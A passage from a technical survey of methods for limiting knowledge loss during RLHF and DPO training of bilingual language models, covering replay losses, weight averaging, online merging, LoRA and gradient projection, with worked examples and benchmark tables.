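No published comparison supports either claim. InternLM2's scores might not have fallen even without the added text, and Qwen's developers give no scores for the smaller amounts of text that they found inadequate. They do give some evidence that preference training still worked under their recipe. On 300 Chinese instructions, annotators rated the 14B RLHF model well above its SFT version.

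InternLM2's preference training reused only a tiny share of its pretraining data. It covered about 200,000 prompts in about 400 iterations. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, the model trained on 60 million tokens of answers and 30 million tokens of pretraining text. Pretraining had used more than two trillion tokens, so preference training repeated only about one in 75,000 of them, far too few to rehearse individual facts. If the loss protected the model's exam scores, it must have done so by discouraging weight changes that harm many facts at once. Knowledge that shares little with the sampled text would get little protection.

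A team can improve its odds of preserving an ability by choosing text that exercises it. InternLM2's developers kept training on whole books and on code repositories joined into sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, in both SFT and RLHF, to preserve the model's ability to handle long documents. They found that the long code samples also improved its programming. To preserve exam knowledge, the obvious choice is textbooks and encyclopedia articles in both languages.

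### Replaying task answers in ChatGLM

ChatGLM's developers had a narrower problem. After RLHF the model forgot its name and produced invalid JSON, and ordinary web pages contain few examples of a model stating its name. So Hou and colleagues replayed a small number of human-written answers to prompts for particular tasks. Their loss, which training minimizes, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r - \beta_S \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_S} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

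$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the preference loss, which for PPO is the negative of the total reward. $\mathcal{D}_S$ is the set of replayed prompts and answers. $\beta_S$ plays the role of $\gamma$, though the paper also uses the letter $\beta$ for the KL coefficient. Only the answer's tokens count toward the next-token loss, since the probability is conditional on the prompt.

The team lists the added loss among the project's main lessons and says it reduces the shift in the model's abilities. But their ablation section, which examines individual parts of the recipe, covers answer length and the reference reward and omits the added loss. The idea is plausible because the replayed examples show the behavior the team wanted to restore, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

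Replayed answers have the advantage of keeping the chat format, which raw pretraining text lacks. Their main weakness is that the model may memorize a small set. ChatGLM's PPO runs lasted 600 to 800 iterations. If a team replays 32 examples per iteration from a set of 1,000, each example is used about 22 times in 700 iterations. If the model memorizes them, their loss falls close to zero and no longer constrains training. A team should keep some examples of each task out of training and track the loss on those.

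A replay loss may also cause forgetting if its answers are unlike what the model would write. It is SFT on a small scale, and SFT on narrow sets of fixed answers caused severe forgetting in the experiments that compared it with on-policy training. Replaying examples that the SFT model has already learned is safer, as is replaying answers that the SFT model wrote and a program or person checked. These answers start with a fairly high probability, so replaying them has little effect until preference training begins to make them less likely.

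Preference data can be selected too. In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) propose selecting data both for PPO and for rehearsing earlier knowledge. With this and a change to the reward model, their training at Tencent AI Lab became more stable and reached higher rewards and win rates. These results show that rehearsal need not impede preference training, but rewards and win rates are weak measures of how much knowledge the model kept.

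### A next-token term in DPO

DPO can use the same remedy. Hou and colleagues write their DPO loss with the same symbol, $\mathcal{L}_r$, so the replay term fits it unchanged. Another option is to apply the next-token loss to the preferred answers in the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

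where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred answer and $\alpha$ is the coefficient. This addresses the weakness that DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable.

Suppose both answers in a pair have 100 tokens and start with a log-probability of −100. Training could lower the preferred answer to −105 and the rejected one to −125, or it could leave the preferred answer at −100 and lower the rejected one to −120. The gap is 20 in both cases, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss is 0.13 either way. With $\alpha = 1$, the added next-token term is 1.05 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, so the total loss is lower when the preferred answer stays as likely as it was at the start.

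If the team didn't divide the next-token loss by the length, the two outcomes would differ by 5 instead of 0.05. The DPO loss for a pair starts at only 0.69, so training with the summed loss would be little more than SFT unless the team made $\alpha$ much smaller.

Zheng and colleagues used a similar combination to train their reward model, which had to predict the text of the preferred answer as well as rank the pair. They gave the next-token loss a coefficient of 1. They used it to make the reward model imitate good answers rather than to protect a chat model's knowledge.

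A next-token loss on preferred answers protects performance only on the kinds of text those answers contain. MiniCPM lost points on the Chinese exams after DPO on mostly English pairs. Adding this loss on the preferred English answers would not have given the model any Chinese to train on. To prevent such a drop, a team would do better to add Chinese passages to the DPO batches. This lengthens training proportionally more in DPO than in PPO, which already includes a slow sampling stage.

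### Setting the weight of each language

In a bilingual model, the coefficient alone does not determine how strongly the added loss protects Chinese. The share of Chinese in the text matters too, and so may the amount. Let $s$ be the share of text tokens that are Chinese. If the PPO term, averaged over the answer tokens, has a weight of 1, the weights of the two languages are

$$w_{\text{zh}} = \gamma\,R\,s, \qquad w_{\text{en}} = \gamma\,R\,(1-s)$$

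When the program averages over the text tokens, $R = 1$. When it weights every text token the same as an answer token before applying $\gamma$, $R$ is the number of text tokens divided by the number of answer tokens.

Suppose each step has 128 answers of 300 tokens, or 38,400 answer tokens, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The table compares InternLM2's ratio of text to PPO data with a ratio eight times as large. It also compares a 27% share of Chinese, as in InternLM2's pretraining data, with an even split. Each cell gives the weight of Chinese, then the weight of English.

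| Text tokens per step | Chinese share | Averaged over text tokens | Same weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,200 | 27% | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| 19,200 | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| 153,600 | 27% | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.54 / 1.46 |
| 153,600 | 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

With the same coefficient, the weight of Chinese ranges from 0.07 to 1.00, so a team that copies a published coefficient without the other settings could easily get that weight wrong by a factor of ten.

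Moving from 27% to 50% Chinese nearly doubles the weight of Chinese but cuts that of English by about a third. To raise Chinese to 0.25 and keep English at 0.365 under averaging, the team needs a coefficient of 0.615 and a Chinese share of 41%. It is easier to treat the two languages as separate losses, each averaged over its own tokens and each with its own coefficient:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \gamma_{\text{zh}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{zh}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big] + \gamma_{\text{en}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{en}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

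The team can then raise one language without touching the other. Mathematics and code could each have their own term as well.

The shares should be counted in tokens, because an even split by passage is only 33% Chinese by token if the Chinese passages average 400 tokens and the English ones 800. The absolute amount of Chinese text also matters. In the first row of the table, 27% of 19,200 tokens is about 5,200 tokens of Chinese, or around ten passages of 500 tokens. Ten passages can cover only a few of C-Eval's 52 subjects, so the Chinese part of the gradient will vary a lot from step to step. More text per step would reduce this variation even if the program averages the loss.

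The pretraining mix is a reasonable starting point for the shares of Chinese and English text, but there is no strong reason to keep it. The text has to offset the harm from preference training, and that harm depends on the preference data. If nearly all the preference pairs are in English, Chinese probably needs the larger coefficient.

The text used for the next-token loss should not contain the benchmark questions. Almost half of C-Eval's validation questions turned up in Common Crawl, so a random sample of Chinese web pages may include some of them with their answers. Training on those pages would reinforce memorized answers and make the added loss look more effective than it is. When Bai and colleagues added instruction data to Qwen's pretraining, they removed every sample that shared a 13-gram (13 consecutive units of text) with a test set they used. The same filter would work here.

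### Choosing the coefficient

According to Bai and colleagues, too large a coefficient considerably hinders learning from the reward model, while too small a one hardly reduces the alignment tax. Part of the first effect arises because AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps the overall size of an update roughly constant. If the text gradient is as large as the preference gradient and points in an unrelated direction, only about 71% of the update's length lies in the direction of the preference gradient. If the text gradient is twice as large, that share falls to about 45%.

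To tell which problem it has, a team needs a comparison run with $\gamma = 0$ and needs to track the next-token loss on held-out passages. A few hundred passages each of Chinese, English, mathematics and code should be enough, since every checkpoint is measured on the same ones. This loss doesn't depend on answer format, so chattier answers can't distort it. A rise of 0.01 means that the model gives each token about 1% less probability on average.

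| Reward, compared with $\gamma = 0$ | Loss on held-out text | Exam scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Rises | Fall | Coefficient too small |
| Much lower | Steady or falling | Steady | Coefficient too large |
| Slightly lower | Steady | Fall | Text unrelated to the exams, or a change in answer format |
| Slightly lower | Steady in one language, rises in the other | Fall in the second language | Wrong balance of languages |
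| Slightly lower | Steady | Steady | Reasonable setting |

If the coefficient on the next-token loss is very large, the model's answers may start to resemble web pages, for instance by continuing after they have answered the question. The KL divergence from the SFT model can then grow even though the reward hardly changes, because the next-token loss pulls the model back towards the base model.

Short runs with coefficients such as 0.1, 0.5 and 2 should show where the curves change. The best choice is usually the smallest coefficient that keeps the held-out loss steady in both languages. The team should repeat these runs whenever it changes the reward model or the scale of the rewards, because the best coefficient may change too.

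PPO with the added loss should be compared with plain PPO at equal reward, not just at an equal number of steps. Suppose 400 steps of plain PPO raise the reward by 1.0 and lower C-Eval by 2.0 points, while 400 steps with the added loss raise the reward by 0.6 and lower C-Eval by 1.0 point. The added loss halves the C-Eval drop at equal steps. Suppose also that plain PPO had already gained 0.6 in reward after 200 steps, with a C-Eval drop of 1.1 points. At equal reward, the added loss then reduces the drop by only 0.1 points, and stopping plain PPO early would produce almost the same model. Zheng and colleagues do not report C-Eval scores at matched rewards, so slower preference training could account for some of the benefit they found.

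If an exam score rises above that of the SFT model, the team can also train the SFT model on the fixed text alone, for the same number of updates and with the same coefficient. If the score rises just as much, the text has repaired damage from SFT, and preference training did not cause the gain.

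## Limiting and averaging weight changes

A team without suitable text to replay can still limit forgetting by restricting how far preference training moves the weights, or by moving them part of the way back afterwards. Averaging the SFT model with the preference-trained one takes minutes and needs no extra data. The Qwen team instead adjusted every training step, which gave Qwen1.5-7B a higher benchmark average and a better conversation score than plain DPO. However, more than half of the lead in the benchmark average comes from ten answers on one test. None of the teams that published scores for these methods tested C-Eval or CMMLU.

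### Changing the strength of the KL penalty

The coefficient $\beta$ in PPO and DPO already controls how far the model moves. In DPO, it sets how far apart the two answers in a pair must move before the loss levels off. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 20 between the two log-ratios brings the loss on a pair down to 0.13. With $\beta = 0.001$, the same loss requires a gap of 2,000, or nearly 7 per token for 300-token answers. No usable model can separate ordinary answers that much, so training keeps widening the gap. A small $\beta$ also makes the gradient smaller, but AdamW rescales gradients, so the steps stay about the same size.

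Lu and colleagues varied the penalty strength $\beta$ on Qwen1.5-7B. Higher values raised the average benchmark score but lowered the scores on two conversation tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Very low values reduced both benchmark and conversation scores. At 0.001, plain DPO scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.97 for the SFT model, and its benchmark average fell too.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit for PPO in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. Between 0.05 and 0.3, smaller coefficients led to a higher final reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached the reward it would otherwise have achieved. This held across more than 20 runs. The warning signs were sudden refusals, answers that broke off mid-sentence and a sharp rise in the value model's loss.

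### Averaging two checkpoints

Weight averaging leaves the training run alone and changes its result. Each weight of the new model lies between its value before preference training and its value after it:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pref}}$$

If a weight was 0.400 in the SFT model and 0.440 after DPO, interpolating with $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 0.412. An ordinary processor can do this calculation for the whole model, so most of the effort goes into testing the results.

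Averaging the weights of the SFT model and the preference-trained model may keep more of the gain than of the damage. Suppose the SFT model is at a minimum of the loss for some old ability, and the preference-trained model is at a minimum of the preference loss. Near a minimum, a loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. A model that is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the SFT model to the preference-trained model then has $\alpha^2$ of the damage and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain. At the halfway point, that is a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain. If every score changed linearly between the two models instead, the halfway point would have half the damage and half the gain, and averaging would be less useful.

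MiniCPM lost 2.7 points on CMMLU during DPO and gained 0.36 on MT-Bench. By this rule, a model halfway between the SFT and DPO weights would lose about 0.7 points on CMMLU and gain 0.27 on MT-Bench. Real models may not follow the rule closely, because an SFT model's weights rarely minimize the loss on exam knowledge, and the benchmarks measure accuracy rather than loss. The models between the two endpoints also have to work, which they usually do when one endpoint was trained from the other.

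Lin and colleagues did the first thorough test of weight averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because it used small models and the old InstructGPT tests of reading comprehension, commonsense and French-to-English translation. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations, then trained it for ten more rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while commonsense scores rose at first and fell later.

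The team then compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on the size of the weight changes, distillation from the SFT model and low-rank training. All of these methods reduced the loss of old abilities, but they also lowered the reward. Averaging kept more of these abilities at a given reward than nearly every alternative. In separate PPO runs, it also did much better than a stronger KL penalty.

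Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with replay, which mixed up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data into training. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on commonsense and translation. They suggest that even this much replayed text was too small a sample of the pretraining data to cover every ability.

They also found that averaging only the lowest third of the layers, and keeping the rest of the preference-trained model, improved both the reward and the old abilities. They attribute this to low-level features, such as word representations, that all tasks share. A refined version gives each third its own $\alpha$ and searches for the combination with the highest reward while keeping the average $\alpha$ fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, it raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the AlpacaEval win rate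 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Splitting the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than splitting it into three.

They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduced the tax without lowering preference scores. According to their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training. That is unlikely to preserve the whole gain in general, so a team should test values from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of copying theirs. It should also plot Chinese and English exam scores separately, because the best setting for one language may leave a loss in the other.

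### Merging with the base model or with specialists

Averaging with the base model instead of the SFT model is riskier because it also undoes part of SFT. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged base models with their finished chat versions to restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of ten answers and gets six right, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence.

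The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, where the merged model is 70% chat model and 30% base model. ToxiGen tests for toxic output, and higher scores mean safer output.

| Test | Base | Merged | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 43.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| MMLU-Pro calibration error | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 29.4 | 55.8 | 71.4 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 22.6 | 32.3 | 49.0 |
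| ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.3 | 82.8 |

The merged model beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions, by more than chance could explain, but it scored a third lower than the chat model on hard mathematics. The toxicity result is more concerning because it shows that even a little averaging can have a large effect. Mixing in just 10% of the base model lowered the ToxiGen score to 58.1, which erased the whole safety gain.

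If Hu and colleagues had tested only knowledge, the merge would have looked like a pure improvement. Teams measuring losses on C-Eval or MMLU therefore need to test an averaged model as fully as a newly trained one, including for safety.

Lin, Yang and colleagues at Baichuan merged models to even out the seesaw effect among their fine-tuned checkpoints. They picked the best checkpoint for each field and combined the weights. They report that the merged models were usually more balanced and that Model Stock, which sets the proportions from the angles between the models' weight changes, did best overall. However, they publish no scores for the merged models or the original checkpoints, so their report is evidence of industrial practice rather than a measurement of how well merging works.

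Their experience with the next stage is more instructive. They ran reinforcement learning on merged models and at first added a next-token loss on the SFT data, much as PPO-ptx does with pretraining text. This pulled the model back towards an ordinary SFT model and undid the merge. They replaced it with a KL penalty on the same data, measured against the merged model. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the 500 tokens that the merged model considers most likely at each point. It asks the model to keep predicting as it did after the merge, whatever the SFT text contains. (Their formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximizes. It should presumably be subtracted.)

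### Merging at every training step

A single average at the end can only choose a point between two finished models. Lu and colleagues wanted training itself to take a better path, so they built the merging into the optimizer. Their method works like this:

1. Before training, the program subtracts the base model's weights from the SFT model's. The result, $\tau$, is the change that SFT made.
2. At each step, AdamW calculates an update $\Delta_t$ from the DPO loss as usual.
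3. The program keeps some entries of $\Delta_t$ and some of $\tau$, and sets the others to zero.
4. It adds a weighted sum of the two to the current weights.

In symbols, with $S$ for the selection in the third step,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,S(\Delta_t) + \alpha\,S(\tau)$$

One version, OnDARE, selects entries at random. The other, OnTIES, selects the entries with the largest absolute values. Where the two changes to a weight have opposite signs, OnTIES uses only the larger one. On the 1.8B model, training stayed stable even when the program discarded 99.95% of the entries at each step.

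The best value of the coefficient $\alpha$ on the 1.8B model was 0.0000005, and much larger values made training unstable. If AdamW alone would raise a weight by 0.000001, and SFT had raised the same weight by 0.002, the added term is 0.000000001, which makes the update 0.1% larger. One pass through 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps, so the added terms total at most 0.024% of the SFT change.

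These terms also push the model further in the direction that SFT took, not back towards the SFT model. The team's first design did pull it back, because it merged the model's entire change since pretraining with $\tau$ at every step. That version was unstable and needed another copy of the base weights in memory, so the team merged only the newest update. It is unclear why such a weak push should prevent forgetting. ChildTuning, an older method that also discards entries of the update but has no SFT term, is the natural control. On Qwen1.5-7B, it had a benchmark average of 58.3 and an MT-Bench score of 7.07, compared with 59.5 and 7.30 for OnDARE. This suggests that the SFT term helps, though each figure comes from a single tuned run.

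The optimizer has to hold $\tau$ in memory throughout training. In 16-bit precision, $\tau$ takes up about 14 gigabytes for a 7B model and 140 gigabytes for a 70B model, spread over the processors. The team also needs the base weights to calculate $\tau$. The method doesn't work with low-rank training unless SFT was low-rank too.

### Ten versions of Qwen1.5-7B

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B on the same English preference pairs with each remedy. The average covers seven categories: mathematics, code, instruction following, reading, knowledge, function calling, and answering in the right language. DARE and TIES are one-time merges that select entries the same way as OnDARE and OnTIES.

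| Version | Code | Right language | MMLU | GSM8K | Average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.0 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 56.4 | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.7 |
| Plain DPO | 22.1 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.7 |
| DPO, best $\beta$ | 23.0 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 6.95 | 11.7 |
| DPO, moving average of weights | 22.6 | 75.4 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 6.86 | 12.9 |
| DPO, low-rank | 22.5 | 77.0 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 7.04 | 11.3 |
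| One-time merge, linear | 24.0 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.0 |
| One-time merge, DARE | 23.3 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 7.05 | 10.1 |
| One-time merge, TIES | 23.8 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 6.97 | 10.3 |
| Online merging, OnTIES | 22.2 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 58.9 | 7.10 | 12.6 |
| Online merging, OnDARE | 22.9 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.9 |

Plain DPO raised the average by 1.1 points, so this model had no alignment tax overall. The losses were in two categories, code and the language check. In code, the model solved 18 fewer of the 500 simple programming problems in MBPP, but its HumanEval score rose by two points. Linear averaging brought the MBPP score back to exactly its SFT level.

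The one-time merges recovered the code score but lost what DPO had gained in conversation, except that DARE kept some of the MT-Bench gain. Their AlpacaEval scores, from 10.0 to 10.3, are no better than the SFT model's. This trade-off is much worse than the square rule predicts or than Lin and colleagues found. The team tried five merging weights for each method but does not say which it chose, so the reason may be that the merged models' weights are close to the SFT model's.

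OnDARE has the best average and the best MT-Bench score. Its average is 1.1 points higher than plain DPO's, and 0.6 of that comes from the language check, where ten more of its 244 answers passed. On Llama-3-8B, the same check accounts for 0.9 of a 1.3-point lead. The MT-Bench result is more reliable, because OnDARE beat plain DPO by 0.12 to 0.24 on all three models, while repeated judging changes a score by about 0.05.

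Online merging did less well with IPO, a relative of DPO, where both versions lowered the benchmark average, from 58.1 to 57.0 for OnDARE and 57.3 for OnTIES. With KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad, both versions raised it. The team also tested merging less often on the 1.8B model, at intervals of 5 to 200 steps. As the interval grew, the MT-Bench score dropped towards that of plain DPO, while the benchmark average fell less. Frequent merging therefore seems to help the preference score more than it prevents forgetting.

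OnTIES may be most clearly useful as protection against a badly chosen $\beta$. OnTIES and plain DPO did about equally well at $\beta = 0.1$, but at 0.001 plain DPO fell to 6.25 on MT-Bench while OnTIES stayed above 6.9.

The table does not show whether these methods prevent knowledge losses in a bilingual model, because MMLU is its only knowledge exam and the MMLU scores hardly change. Methods that restrain weight changes do not distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so they can also reduce gains. Plain DPO sharply raised the score on Math23K, a Chinese arithmetic test, to 81.6, and every remedy with a published score lost part of that gain. OnDARE scored 79.2 and OnTIES 73.6.

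### Low-rank training

Low-rank training, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and learns a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it also limits the directions in which the weights can change. On Qwen1.5-7B, it did about as well as the one-time merges.

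It doesn't limit how far the model moves in those directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, fine-tuned two finished chat models on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT, DPO or both in sequence. The table gives MMLU scores. "General data" means mixing in another 10,000 ordinary examples.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Qwen2.5-7B: SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
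|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| No remedy | 70.0 | 66.2 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| Weight averaging | 70.6 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| LoRA | 69.1 | 69.6 | 61.2 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
| General data | 67.4 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 |
| Gradient projection | 70.9 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 70.6 |

Each of these scores corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 1,400, so the team probably tested on a sample of that size. The standard error is then about 1.2 points, so most of the differences could be chance, but the losses with LoRA are too large for that. After SFT and DPO in sequence, both models scored more than seven points lower with LoRA than without it. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 64.3 before training to 29.4. Part of the reason may be that LoRA usually needs a larger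 learning rate than full training. A team that uses LoRA to save memory should measure forgetting as carefully as it would for full training.

### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection, the remedy that Sun and colleagues propose, targets the harmful part of each update. They take small sets of ordinary examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples in each. Every few steps they calculate the gradient of the loss on each set. From these they form perpendicular directions $u_j$ of length one, and remove the part of the training gradient $g$ that lies along them:

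$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j (g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

If $g = (3, 4)$ and the only reference direction is $(1, 0)$, the projected gradient is $(0, 4)$. To first order, a small step along it leaves the loss on the reference examples unchanged. If those examples resemble the exam, the projection sets the product $g_C\cdot g_P$ to zero. This product determines whether a preference update harms exam answers.

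The projection has two limits that follow from the formula. It removes the shared part of the gradient even when that part would help the old ability, so a model that would have improved at Chinese mathematics loses that improvement. If AdamW then rescales each weight's gradient separately, the update is no longer exactly perpendicular to the reference directions.

The strongest result is for Llama after DPO. Without a remedy, its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points, about four standard errors. Projection prevented the whole drop, while averaging and mixing in general data each prevented most or all of it. The three remedies differed in how much of DPO's safety gain they kept. Plain DPO raised the score on StrongReject, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, from 56.6 to 97.7. Projection kept 71% of that gain, averaging kept 40%, and mixing in general data kept only 2%.

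The MMLU results for Qwen give no reason to prefer projection, which scored slightly below training with no remedy in the two settings that included DPO. Averaging was the steadiest method on MMLU, and its score was at most one point below the starting score in each of the six columns.

Projection also raised the SFT training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although the run processed only 11% more tokens. Training with general data mixed in took just over 4 hours. Each stored direction is as large as the model, so storing two for a 7B model takes about 28 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

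The choice of reference examples matters as much as the choice of text does for a next-token loss. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 3.3% on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual recall in English. It scored 1.9% with only the helpfulness set and 3.2% with only the truthfulness set. A bilingual team would therefore want separate directions for Chinese and English knowledge. Sun and colleagues report no Chinese benchmark, so it is unknown whether English directions protect performance in Chinese.

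### Choosing a remedy and adding a next-token loss

| Remedy | Extra cost | Extra data | Evidence in English | Evidence in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Several training runs | None | Reduces the tax but can cancel the gain from preference training | Math23K and the language check, two model families |
| Averaging with the SFT model | Minutes, plus testing | None | Good on MMLU and older tests; mixed on preference scores | The same two tests |
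| LoRA | Saves memory | None | From harmless to a loss of over seven points on MMLU | The same two tests |
| Online merging | One more copy of the weights | Base model's weights | Better MT-Bench scores on three models; small benchmark gains | The same two tests |
| Gradient projection | About 60% more time in SFT; one copy of the weights per direction | A few hundred examples | Prevents one clear fall on MMLU | None |

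Averaging should come first, because it needs only the two checkpoints already required to measure the tax. If some $\alpha$ restores the exam scores in both languages and keeps most of the preference gain, the team can stop there. If the Chinese scores recover only when $\alpha$ is so small that the gain is gone, the training run needs to include practice on Chinese, which a next-token loss on Chinese text would provide.

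Replay and averaging can also be combined. Lin and colleagues found that each was better on different abilities, and averaging can be applied after a PPO-ptx run as easily as after a plain PPO run. The team should then search for $\alpha$ again, since a model that has forgotten less needs less correction. When preference training starts from a merged model, Baichuan's experience suggests that a KL penalty on the replayed text works better than a next-token loss.

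If the team combines projection with a next-token loss, it should project the preference gradient first and then add the text gradient. Projecting the sum would also remove much of the text gradient, because text that exercises an ability has a gradient close to the reference direction for that ability. Online merging has a milder version of this problem because it discards entries from the whole update, including the part that comes from the text. A coefficient tuned with AdamW may therefore be wrong for online merging.
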